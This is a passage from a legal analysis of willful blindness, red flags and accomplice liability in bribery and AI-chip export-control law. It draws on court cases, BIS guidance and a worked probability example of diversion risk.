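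The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a looser test in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). A company would have counted as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its position would think the fact more likely than not. Criminal cases would have kept a separate standard. BIS called the "more likely than not" wording a clarification of existing practice, but many of the 18 public comments disputed this. BIS withdrew the proposal in a 2006 notice of the same title, concluding that it would not make the rules clearer or more effective.

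The sales director who never opened the report would probably have been liable under the 2004 proposal. Under the current wording she has a good defense, because she did not know the facts she is accused of disregarding.

But BIS has sometimes read the definition broadly. It concluded that Unisol knew from another company's notice that its sale and transfer of cameras broke the rules. The law firm GW Thompson Law points out that the charging letter did not say whether anyone at Unisol had read the notice. If an unread warning is enough, the standard in practice is close to negligence.

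### Is willful blindness as bad as knowledge?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by arguing that willfully blind people are as much to blame as people who know. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- A person who knows that a payment will fund a bribe, and makes it anyway, deserves more blame than one who is merely careless.
- A willfully blind person thinks the bribe is very likely, and also makes the payment.
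- They are uncertain only because they chose to be, in order to protect themselves, so their uncertainty does not excuse them.
- They are therefore equally to blame, and the law may treat them as if they knew.

One objection is that people can have good reasons not to find out. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, gave the example of a defense lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand. He doubted that this lawyer is obviously as bad as one who knowingly presents false testimony. An AI developer that promises a hospital not to read its prompts also has a good reason not to know what they contain.

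The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch accepts this point and narrows the argument. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), he bases blame on a duty to make reasonable inquiries. A person breaches this duty if they foresee the risk, know they could investigate without undue harm and decide not to. According to a summary of his view in *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a person who then goes ahead recklessly is as much to blame as if they had known. This version would excuse the developer if reading the prompts would seriously harm patients' privacy, but it would not excuse a server maker that could have visited a building.

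A second difficulty is how strong the suspicion must be. Husak and Callender imagine a stranger who pays two tourists to carry a suitcase each and tells them that one suitcase is empty. Each tourist then has a 50% chance of carrying drugs, and with three tourists and two empty suitcases the chance falls to a third. Husak and Callender think all of these tourists are willfully ignorant, so they reject requiring a high probability. But they also say that a person is less to blame the weaker their suspicion is. That makes it hard to believe that a tourist with a one-in-three chance is as guilty as a courier who has seen the drugs. Requiring a high probability makes the claim of equal blame more convincing, but it lets some people who avoided finding out go free.

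Sarch also argues, in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, that if courts treat willfully blind people as knowing because they are equally to blame, they should treat some reckless people the same way, even if those people did nothing to avoid the truth. A server maker that didn't care enough to ask may be no less to blame than one that canceled a visit to avoid finding out. The Supreme Court's requirement of deliberate avoidance may be morally arbitrary, but it gives jurors something more definite to look for than indifference.

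Kennedy mainly objected that judges should not convict someone under a law that requires knowledge the person didn't have, even if that person is as much to blame as someone who knew. He argued that only the legislature can widen the law. He also thought the doctrine was often unnecessary, since jurors can treat attempts to avoid evidence as a sign that someone already knew. Husak and Callender, too, object to convicting people who lack the mental state that a statute requires. The objection has force where a statute says only "knowingly", but not against the FCPA or the EAR, whose definitions of knowledge already include awareness of a high probability.

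### When the facts are spread among employees

Suppose a salesperson knows that a reseller has never supplied a data center, a finance clerk sees a payment from an unrelated company in Hong Kong, and an engineer knows that the building lacks power. None of them thinks diversion is likely, but anyone with all three facts would.

The *Global-Tech* test works badly here because it depends on what someone believed, and nobody believed that the servers were going to China. The EAR don't settle the matter either. When BIS accused Amplifier Research of acting with knowledge of illegal exports, Export Law Blog noted that the regulations don't specify when a company counts as knowing something, or whether it counts as knowing everything that any of its employees knows.

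US courts have disagreed about whether to add employees' knowledge together when deciding what a company knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge had told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. In 2010 another appeals court rejected that approach in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC.

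Combining facts that different departments held innocently comes close to punishing a company for poor communication, which is a form of negligence. The case for willful blindness is much stronger if a manager suspected diversion and stopped the departments from sharing information so that nobody would work it out. That manager would be willfully blind, and the company would normally be liable for what the manager did on its behalf.

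### When a lawyer advises against asking

Bourke's lawyer testified that he told Bourke he could not look the other way if he thought there might be bribes. A lawyer might instead advise a seller not to ask a reseller about its customers, because the answer might be awkward.

That advice would probably make the seller's position worse, because it would suggest that the seller was suspicious enough to consult a lawyer and then deliberately avoided the answer. An individual who honestly thought the lawyer had found a lawful way to proceed might use the advice to argue that they did not act willfully, and the FCPA requires willfulness for a criminal conviction. But the advice would not give them a sincere belief that no bribe was coming. To use the advice as a defense, they would also normally have to let prosecutors see what they had told the lawyer, which is dangerous if they left out the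 most important fact, as Pentalpha did.

A lawyer can also have a proper reason to advise a client to delay asking questions. For example, asking a suspected smuggler about its customers could prompt it to destroy documents, so the lawyer might recommend stopping shipments and investigating quietly first. A seller that follows this advice has stopped supplying the suspect and is not trying to remain ignorant.

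### When a contract hides the end user

A distributor may insist on keeping its customers' names confidential because it fears the manufacturer will sell to them directly. The manufacturer can then say that its contract prevented it from finding out who received the chips.

A manufacturer that signed a contract with a confidentiality clause for ordinary commercial reasons, and had no suspicions, was not willfully blind when it signed. For willful blindness, Husak and Callender would require that the truth was available through quick, reliable and ordinary measures. They add that a courier given a locked suitcase and no key could still have asked what was inside before accepting it. Similarly, a manufacturer that already suspected its distributor could have refused the confidentiality clause.

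The case is harder when a manufacturer becomes suspicious partway through a contract with a clause that keeps it from learning customers' names. Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would need to show that the manufacturer took a deliberate step to avoid the truth after becoming suspicious, such as renewing the clause or turning down the distributor's offer to name a customer. The EAR are stricter, because the manufacturer can be liable for consciously disregarding what it already knows, whatever the reason for the clause. It can still ask the distributor for permission to see a customer's name, and refuse to ship if the distributor says no.

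## Red flags and the duty to ask further

A red flag is a fact about a deal or counterparty that should prompt a seller to ask more questions before going ahead. Selling despite a red flag is not in itself an offence, but the flag can be used as evidence of what the seller knew. If an agent asks for five times the usual commission and the seller pays it without asking why, prosecutors can argue that the seller was aware of a high probability of bribery.

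Export rules create a duty to inquire. Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the "Know Your Customer" guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches to the Export Administration Regulations, a seller that sees no red flags can generally rely on what its customer tells it. If a red flag appears in information that reaches the seller, it must ask about the end user, the end use and the destination. BIS says the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations, so the duty seems to come from the regulations' definition of "knowledge". A seller that ships without finding an explanation for the flag risks being found to have known of a violation.

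The FCPA contains no separate duty to ask further about red flags, but companies that use intermediaries follow a similar practice. In *The Master List of Third-Party Corruption Red Flags*, Ellis (2014) advises that a red flag need not rule out an agent or distributor but does call for closer review and perhaps extra controls on the relationship.

Sellers of advanced chips are now less free to wait for a red flag before investigating a customer. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends checking every new customer, including its date of incorporation and ownership. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, requires chip exporters, foundries and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers as part of a new license requirement.

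### From noticing a flag to deciding on the sale

If a Malaysian reseller orders 200 servers for a building that can power only 20, someone at the server maker must first notice the mismatch, and the engineer who knows about the power supply may never see the order. BIS warns that a company can be legally treated as knowing what its employees know, and tells companies to set up procedures that bring such facts to senior staff. In March 2024, BIS also began sending companies lists of foreign firms that, according to commercial data, had diverted sensitive goods to Russia, and asked the companies to check their dealings with those firms for red flags.

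The server maker should then ask the reseller to explain. For chips, BIS suggests asking whether the customer will use the goods, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A customer that plans to resell should give the next buyer's name and address. The seller should also ask where the servers will be installed and where the end user's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A refusal to answer may be another red flag, even if the reseller says it is only protecting its customer list.

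How much a seller must ask depends on its position in the transaction. In a 2004 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected more from a manufacturer that negotiates a sale of custom equipment to an end user in a familiar industry than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. It also noted that a freight forwarder might recognize an odd delivery route that the exporter would miss. The Bureau withdrew the proposal, so it is a guide to the agency's thinking and not a rule.

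Next, the seller should check the answer against a source the customer does not control. If the reseller says the building has a new power connection, an engineer can visit, or the electricity supplier can confirm it. BIS recommends asking the data center for a written statement that it can run the equipment, and regards a site visit or an independent auditor as the best way to confirm that statement. Sometimes checking a public website is enough, as it would have been to expose the false discount request at Oracle.

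Before shipping, the seller should record the flag, the answer, the evidence and who made the decision. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, investigators often demand documents and interviews at short notice, and sometimes copy a company's devices, partly to assess how the company checked end users. A record made at the time can show that the seller had an honest reason to go ahead, or that a manager accepted a weak excuse.

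If the seller has explained the red flag, it can make the sale. If concerns remain, BIS tells the seller either to refuse the order or to submit the facts, usually in a license application, and wait before shipping the servers.

### The warning against self-blinding

A company's duty to inquire depends on the information it receives, so a seller might try to avoid receiving awkward information. BIS warns companies, "Do not self-blind." It gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the real end use or destination. Such a policy would not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an "aggravating factor" in an enforcement case.

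BIS also writes that a company "could be regarded" as self-blinding if it has no procedures for passing facts to senior staff. That is much broader than the Supreme Court's test for willful blindness, which requires a deliberate act. A court might well want evidence that somebody meant to keep the facts from senior staff.

Two US senators, Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, have applied the warning to Nvidia. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they told the commerce secretary that Nvidia's due diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced" and reminded him that self-blinding is no defense. Nvidia's chief executive had said there was no evidence of diversion, and the senators cited public reports that contradicted this. But they identified no information that Nvidia had arranged not to receive, and the indictment that prompted their letter charged three individuals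 linked to Supermicro, not Nvidia.

### What resolves a red flag

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2004 proposal gave an example of resolving a red flag. A customer suddenly changes the delivery address, which is suspicious, and the seller then establishes that a fire has damaged the original building. The fire resolves the flag because it explains the sudden change and the seller can verify that it happened.

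For the Malaysian order, proof of a new power connection or a confirmed plan to spread the servers over ten buildings would resolve the flag. A signed promise not to re-export the servers would not, because a smuggler would sign it as readily as an honest buyer. A search showing that the reseller is not on a government blacklist would not resolve it either, because the building would still have power for only 20 of the 200 servers. Splitting the order into ten shipments of 20 to the same building would only make the problem harder to see.

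Sellers have no routine way to find out whether BIS would accept an explanation for a red flag. The 2004 proposal included a safe harbor, which never took effect, that would have let a seller report a flag and its explanation to BIS before shipping. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. If it agreed that the seller had resolved the flag, it would not have taken enforcement action over it, provided that the seller had withheld nothing and did not actually know otherwise. A seller can still send BIS the facts, but for most orders it has to judge the explanation itself.

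### How the flags for bribery and chips compare

BIS developed its general list of red flags in the mid-1980s. The list had 12 entries in 2004 and 29 by the end of 2025, and most of the additions concern chipmaking or supercomputers. The last two entries currently matter little. One refers to a category of controlled AI model weights that BIS abolished in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS has suspended the other, about buyers owned by blacklisted companies, until January 10, 2027, under its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

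The May 2025 guidance added 11 flags for advanced chips. The table compares examples from that guidance and the general list with the bribery flags that Ellis collected.

| What the seller doubts | Bribery | Exports in general | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the counterparty do what it says? | Agent has no relevant experience or staff | Small bakery orders sophisticated lasers | Data center cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space |
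| Is it a real business? | Recently formed, or uses a mail drop as its address | Little or no business background | Barely any online presence, or a home address for a large order |
| Where will the money or goods go? | Unusually high commission, or payment to a third country | Freight forwarder listed as the final destination | Installation address unknown |
| Who is behind it? | Family or business ties to an official | Evasive about the end use | Will not say where its parent company has its headquarters |

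The first two rows are almost the same for bribery and chips, because a front company looks similar whether it exists to pass on money or servers. In November 2025, US prosecutors alleged that a group had used a Florida company called Janford Realtor to buy restricted chips and send them to China. Morrison Foerster describes it as a company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, so the product didn't fit the buyer's business, as in the example of the bakery and the lasers.

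The lower rows differ more. Bribery flags are often about payments and personal relationships, so a company that hires agents has to judge whether a 15% commission is too high or whether a cousin in the ministry matters. Many chip flags are about physical facts, such as whether a building has enough electricity for 200 servers, so a chip seller can often resolve them more conclusively.

One red flag on the general list is a particular problem for companies that sell through distributors. BIS applies it when the final owner or user is uncertain, for example when a distributor that would never use the equipment orders something the supplier normally customizes or installs for the end user. BIS specifically names advanced computing products as items whose users a seller would typically know. A server maker that sells such systems to a distributor without learning who will run them may therefore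 face a red flag even if it has noticed nothing odd about the distributor.

A seller's place in the chain also affects which red flags it can see. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, with exporting AI chips to China. They alleged that ALX listed freight forwarders as the final recipients and took payments from companies that received no goods. ALX's supplier would probably not have seen either of these things, but it could have found out that the founders set up ALX 20 days after the relevant license requirement began. A developer that runs its own model can see other red flags after the sale, in how customers use the model.

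### From red flags to a probability

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a seller can learn from two red flags and an inspection. Suppose a server maker receives 10,000 orders, and 2% of them, or 200, will end in diversion. The first flag is that the buyer is only a few months old. It appears in 50% of diverted orders and 10% of honest ones, so it is five times as likely in a diverted order. The second is that an unrelated company pays the bill. It appears in 40% of diverted orders and 5% of honest ones, so it is eight times as likely. An inspector then visits the site, and every honest buyer passes, as does one in five smugglers.

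| | Diverted orders | Honest orders | Chance of diversion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All orders | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Buyer is new | 100 | 980 | 9% |
| Buyer is new and a stranger pays | 40 | 49 | 45% |
| Both flags, but the site passes inspection | 8 | 49 | 14% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds, the ratio of diverted orders to honest ones. The odds start at 2 to 98. Multiplying them by 5 and then by 8 gives about 0.82 to 1, or a 45% chance of diversion. A diverted order is one fifth as likely as an honest one to pass inspection, so a pass divides the odds by 5 and lowers the chance to about 14%.

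The base rate, meaning the share of all orders that end in diversion, matters as much as the flags. Although the first flag is five times as common among smugglers, more than 90% of the buyers who raise it are honest, because honest buyers far outnumber smugglers. Both flags together would imply about a 7% chance of diversion if the base rate were 0.2%, but an 82% chance if it were 10%. Most sellers don't know the true rate for their own orders, so they should be wary of precise figures.

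The calculation also assumes that the two flags are independent, so that having one does not make the other more likely, either among smugglers or among honest buyers. Many flags on the official lists are not independent. A new company often has no website, no trading history and a borrowed office, and all three may simply reflect that it is new. If, among new buyers, the second flag is only twice as likely in a diverted order as in an honest one, the chance of diversion is 17% rather than 45%. Counting flags can therefore exaggerate the danger, and a seller learns more from a second flag of a different kind, such as a strange payment or an implausible building.

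A passed inspection is reassuring only to the extent that smugglers would fail it. If half of them can pass, by borrowing a data center for the day or filling one with dummy servers, the chance of diversion after a pass is 29%. If all of them can pass, the chance is still 45%, the same as before the visit. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a US case in which prosecutors allege that a defendant helped organize sham inspections. Repeating the same visit adds little, because a buyer who fooled the first inspector can probably fool the second. An unannounced visit, or one that checks the serial numbers of running machines months later, is a better test.

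### What "high probability" means as a number

The EAR don't put a percentage on "high probability". If it means "more likely than not", as the Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2004, the threshold is just over 50%, and a seller that ships despite a 45% chance of misuse falls just below it. Many people would put the threshold higher, since a 51% chance of rain is not usually called a high probability.

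BIS has sometimes avoided the question by declaring that a whole class of transactions meets the standard. In May 2025 it told companies to presume that dealings in certain China-linked AI chips would break the rules. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, called this BIS's first "high probability" presumption.

An estimate of 45% should not reassure a seller much. The seller could have sent an inspector, who in this example would have caught 32 of the 40 smugglers and turned away no honest buyers. Shipping without an inspection could itself become evidence of conscious disregard.

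An order that passes inspection but still has a 14% chance of diversion is a harder case. That is not a high probability, so a seller that shipped without asking further would probably not be liable if the servers reached China. But the risk is seven times the starting rate, and nobody has explained why a stranger is paying. BIS tells sellers to stop if they still have "reasons for concern", which is a lower standard than high probability. A careful seller would therefore ask about the payment before shipping.

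### Do lists encourage box-ticking?

Critics of red-flag lists worry that employees will check the items and stop thinking. Smugglers can also read the lists and build a website, buy a company that is several years old and rent an office, each of which removes a flag.

Some of the flags are also so broad that a seller learns very little from them. The BIS guidance of May 2025 flags customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, as well as customers that did but have bought significantly more since. Because the market has grown so fast, these two flags together must cover a large share of honest buyers. Similarly, Ellis lists success fees as a bribery flag, although sales agents are commonly paid that way. Staff who see the same warning on almost every file will probably learn to ignore it.

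BIS says its lists of red flags are incomplete, and Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is enough in every case and that leaving one out does not necessarily make a company's checks inadequate. Lists are still useful because they give a junior employee something to point to when a sales director wants to ship before the end of the quarter, and they make it harder for the director to claim later that nobody could have known. The better remedy for box-ticking is to require a written explanation for each serious flag, supported by evidence from sources other than the customer, and to drop flags that almost every buyer raises.

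### Flags based on country or region

Region is a similarly imprecise signal. Ellis lists work in a country known for corruption as a red flag for bribery. For chips, BIS recommends extra care with customers outside a group of close US partners. Suppose 6% of orders from one country end in diversion, three times the rate in the example above. The other 94% are still legitimate, and a seller that refuses every order from that country punishes honest buyers for their neighbors' conduct. Location is still relevant, though, because if a buyer there raised the same two flags, the chance of diversion would be 72% instead of 45%.

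An exporter has to ask where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, because it needs a license to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. But neither of BIS's lists treats a person's nationality or ethnicity as a red flag. A seller that does, for example by distrusting a buyer because its owner was born in China, has gone beyond the guidance.

Since November 2026, BIS has also required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS now makes part of the decision for nervous sellers, but an honest Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a license that an American competitor in the same city may not need.

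An American address is also weak evidence that a buyer is legitimate. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. Arnold & Porter therefore advises sellers to identify the end user even for buyers in the United States. A seller can reasonably check orders from some locations more closely than others, as long as buyers who pass the checks can still get their servers.

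## Knowing that some buyers will misuse a product, without knowing which

A red flag concerns one buyer or one order, but sellers also know things about their buyers as a group. A server maker that follows the news has general knowledge that some resellers send restricted servers to China, even if nothing in its own files points to any of them. It has specific knowledge if it knows that a particular reseller does this.

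A seller can be almost certain that some of its buyers will misuse a product and still have little reason to suspect any particular one. Suppose a server maker has 200 resellers, and each independently has a 2% chance of being a smuggler. The server maker can be 98% sure that it supplies at least one smuggler. But it can also be 98% sure that any given reseller is honest, so it has little reason to refuse that reseller's order.

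US law usually requires specific knowledge before it treats a seller as an accomplice, someone who shares responsibility for another person's crime. A seller can become an accomplice by agreeing with the criminal to commit the crime (conspiracy) or by helping the criminal in order to make the crime succeed (aiding and abetting). Willful blindness rarely substitutes for specific knowledge, because the *Global-Tech* test requires the seller to believe that a particular fact is probably true.

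### Sugar and morphine

An early example is *United States v. Falcone*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1940. Prosecutors charged 68 people over 22 illegal stills near Utica, New York. A jury convicted 21 of the defendants, including five wholesalers who sold sugar, yeast or cans. Two of the wholesalers, the Falcones, sold sugar to grocers, who resold some of it to distillers. Another wholesaler refused to give a distiller credit because the distiller's business was "too risky", which suggests that the wholesaler knew what the business was.

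An appeals court overturned the wholesalers' conspiracy convictions, and the Supreme Court agreed. At most, the evidence showed that some wholesalers knew distillers would use their goods. It did not show that they knew of the conspiracy, and nobody can join an agreement without knowing it exists. The ruling was narrow because prosecutors had not charged the wholesalers with aiding and abetting illegal distilling.

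Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a seller's conviction. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as the average doctor needed.

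In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned Direct Sales that doctors with drug convictions were getting drugs from it. About 27% of the 204 convicted doctors were its customers, although the country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers. The warning, as the court describes it, did not name Tate. But the Bureau also told the company how much morphine a normal doctor ordered, so the company could tell from its own sales records that Tate's orders were not normal.

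Direct Sales responded by limiting Tate to 1,000 tablets per order. When he asked for 1,100 on one form, it sent 1,000 and advised him to order the other 100 on a separate form. It also enclosed a sticker suggesting that he stock up at a discount.

The conviction depended on this encouragement. The court said that a seller who passively fills orders might not be a conspirator, even if it knows that the customer is breaking the law. Knowledge of a specific customer's crime was therefore necessary for a conviction, but not always sufficient.

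The court also distinguished ordinary goods such as sugar from restricted goods such as morphine and machine guns. An unusually large order for sugar may only raise suspicion, but one for morphine can prove that the seller knew of a crime, because morphine has few lawful uses outside controlled channels. Advanced AI chips fall between the two. Export rules limit who can receive them, but an American company can lawfully buy thousands, and many honest buyers have increased their orders quickly. A large chip order is therefore weaker evidence than Tate's orders were, unless the seller can compare it with information such as the power supply of the buyer's building.

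### Social media companies and ISIS

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), people harmed by an ISIS attack in Turkey sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for aiding and abetting it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), they alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit members and raise money, and failed to remove its accounts.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had not encouraged ISIS, and they had treated it like their billion-plus other users. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. He argued that a looser rule could make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse of their goods, however distant their connection with the wrongdoer (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*).

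The same reasoning would protect a model developer that knows only that some of its millions of users are fraudsters.

### Gun makers, distributors and dealers

The American gun trade resembles the chip trade more closely, because it has several layers of intermediaries. Manufacturers sell to distributors, which sell to dealers. Some dealers then sell to straw buyers, who pretend to be buying for themselves and pass the guns to traffickers (Howe 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*).

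In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers. It argued that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to control their distribution chains, and designed and advertised guns to appeal to drug cartels.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun companies over criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico could not simply argue that the manufacturers were careless. One exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns, including by aiding and abetting someone else's violation. In 2024 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead under this exception, comparing the manufacturers to Direct Sales.

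The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints long excerpts from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any sale in which a particular manufacturer helped a particular dealer supply a particular trafficker. A company can be an accomplice to a whole category of crimes only if its help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

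Mexico's case fell short of that standard partly because it alleged only that the gun makers sold to rogue dealers on the same terms as honest ones. Direct Sales, by contrast, had given Tate special discounts and pushed him to buy more.

The distribution chain also protected the manufacturers. They sold to independent distributors, so Mexico needed to give some reason to think that the manufacturers paid attention to individual dealers "two levels down", and it did not. Kagan added that the result would be the same even if the manufacturers knew everything their distributors knew, because Mexico had not shown that the distributors could identify the rogue dealers either. Mexico did not name the dealers itself, and it acknowledged in its complaint that government agencies only sporadically told companies which dealers had sold the guns used in Mexican crimes.

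Kagan accepted that the manufacturers could do more to find rogue dealers and cut them off. But she treated this as a failure to act, which rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the company has a separate legal duty to act. The argument about design and advertising failed because many law-abiding people also buy military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names.

A chip maker that sells through distributors on standard terms, and knows only that some chips are diverted, would have much the same defense. The argument about the distribution chain would be weaker for Nvidia, though, because prosecutors say its whitelist of approved buyers included Flying Tiger, the reseller in the Keelung case. A company that approves resellers by name would find it hard to argue that it pays no attention to them. The approval does not prove that Nvidia knew of any smuggling, however, and prosecutors have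 not charged the company.

This reasoning could give manufacturers an incentive not to vet their resellers, since those that don't will have less specific knowledge. For chips, BIS's warning against self-blinding counters that incentive.

Mexico also lost before it could demand the companies' internal documents. A claimant or prosecutor with internal emails about a named reseller would have a much stronger case.

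### Is continuing to sell a failure to act?

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), argues that the distinction between acting and failing to act is too easy to manipulate. A driver who hits a pedestrian has failed to brake, but the law treats that as bad driving, not as an omission. Similarly, a manufacturer acts each time it ships guns to a rogue dealer, yet it can describe its conduct as a failure to stop. A company with a long record of routine sales can present the next one as a continuation of its usual business.

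The criticism partly applies to chips, because each shipment of servers is a separate decision, but it does not remove the need to know which reseller is diverting them. The comment's main example is a lawsuit over the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. The victims' families alleged that Bushmaster Firearms had continued to supply a dealer, Bull's Eye Shooter Supply, even though federal audits regularly found guns missing from its stock. The two companies settled for $2.5 million, so no court decided whether Bushmaster was liable. The comment acknowledges that Mexico's case may have been weaker because Mexico accused an unidentified group, whereas the families accused one named dealer.

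Legislatures can create the separate duty to act that Mexico's case lacked. A New York law from 2021 lets people sue gun makers, wholesalers and dealers whose sales endanger public safety. The gun industry challenged the law, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal (Stemple, 2026, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to New York Law*).

BIS may have created a similar duty for chip exporters with its new license requirement, which calls for "robust due diligence" on customers. Prosecutors could argue that a company failed a legal duty by skipping those checks. They would still have to prove that the company wanted the diversion to succeed, and the rule is too new for courts to have tested the argument.

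### Cox v. Sony: 163,000 notices

In March 2026 the Supreme Court went further in a copyright case. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because some of its customers were downloading pirated songs. Over about two years, a monitoring company hired by Sony sent Cox more than 163,000 notices, each identifying the internet address of a customer accused of infringement, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

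All nine justices ruled for Cox. Seven of them held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced them to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, 2026). Lower courts had long asked whether a company knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The majority seems to have rejected that test (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026).

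Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but not the rule. Sotomayor thought Cox lacked specific knowledge because an internet address identifies only a connection, which everyone in a household, coffee shop or dormitory may share. She objected that the majority's rule would protect a provider even if it knowingly served a website that hosted only illegally obtained material, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

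A model developer that sells through a reseller can face the same problem as Cox. It may see only one account for thousands of users, so a report of fraud may identify the account but not the fraudster. The Cox ruling covers only copyright, so it does not decide when a developer is liable for fraud. If other courts borrowed its rule, a developer would usually avoid liability, but not if it sold a model trained specifically to write scam emails.

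None of these cases changes the export rules, under which awareness of a high probability of diversion is enough, even if the seller did nothing to encourage it.

### Negligence and the missiles in Ukraine

A seller can be liable for negligence even if it did not know about a particular buyer or want a crime to succeed. The claimant must show that the seller owed them a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused their injury. Courts are often reluctant to make companies protect strangers from criminals, but are more willing when a company's own conduct has increased the danger. A seller's general knowledge of misuse can help the claimant. If a company knows that some of its resellers supply smugglers, it can foresee diversion, and a reasonable company might screen all its resellers.

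Lawsuits filed in Texas in December 2025 tested this approach against chip makers. Lawyers for five Ukrainian civilians injured or killed in Russian missile and drone attacks sued Texas Instruments, Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and the distributor Mouser Electronics. They alleged that the companies knew or should have known that third parties were passing their components to Russia. Government agencies, forensic investigators and journalists had reported the diversion, but the companies allegedly failed to screen their distributors properly, according to The Texas Lawbook. The companies moved the lawsuits to federal court in February 2026.

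The companies asked the judge, Sidney Fitzwater, to dismiss the case at a hearing in May. Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, describes their defenses:

- **Causation:** Investigators had found chips from many manufacturers in the weapons, so the plaintiffs could not link these four companies' products, or any misconduct, to the attacks in question.
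- **Federal law:** Export controls are a federal matter, so a state negligence claim conflicts with them.
- **Time limits:** The plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. Their lawyers replied that war suspends it.

Fitzwater also asked how a court would know what ordinary care was. A lawyer for the plaintiffs answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." He could have given a more specific answer, because he had already told the judge that export rules require companies to know their customers and look for red flags. A jury could use those rules to judge what a careful seller would have done.

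On July 1, 2026, Fitzwater dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged causation. As Curriden reported, they needed to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries and that the harm would not have happened without it. But Fitzwater rejected the argument that federal law displaced the plaintiffs' claims. That part of the ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a company cannot rely on export controls alone to block a negligence claim.

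To prove causation, the victims would have to trace a chip from the missile that hit them to a particular company, and to a sale that a careful company would have refused. They might also have to show that Russia could not have bought a substitute. Proving who caused the harm usually takes specific facts like these, although general knowledge may be enough to prove that someone could foresee it.

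A newer lawsuit may be easier in one respect because it focuses on a single company's equipment. In August 2026, Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families sued Ubiquiti, a New York company, alleging that its wireless equipment was a key part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*.

Victims of AI misuse could more easily prove causation when the developer runs the model itself. A developer that keeps records of its users' requests may be able to show which account was used to write a scam email and when. If the email came from an open-weight model on the fraudster's own computer, the developer would have no such records.

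### How a seller acquires specific knowledge

The simplest way for a seller to learn which reseller is suspect is a warning that names it. Once BIS has written to a chip maker about a particular reseller, the chip maker can no longer argue that it knew only that some resellers divert chips. How much the warning proves depends on its source and detail. A government letter listing the serial numbers of diverted servers is strong evidence. An anonymous tip is weaker, because it might come from a competitor, and a seller that receives one should investigate before deciding that the reseller is guilty.

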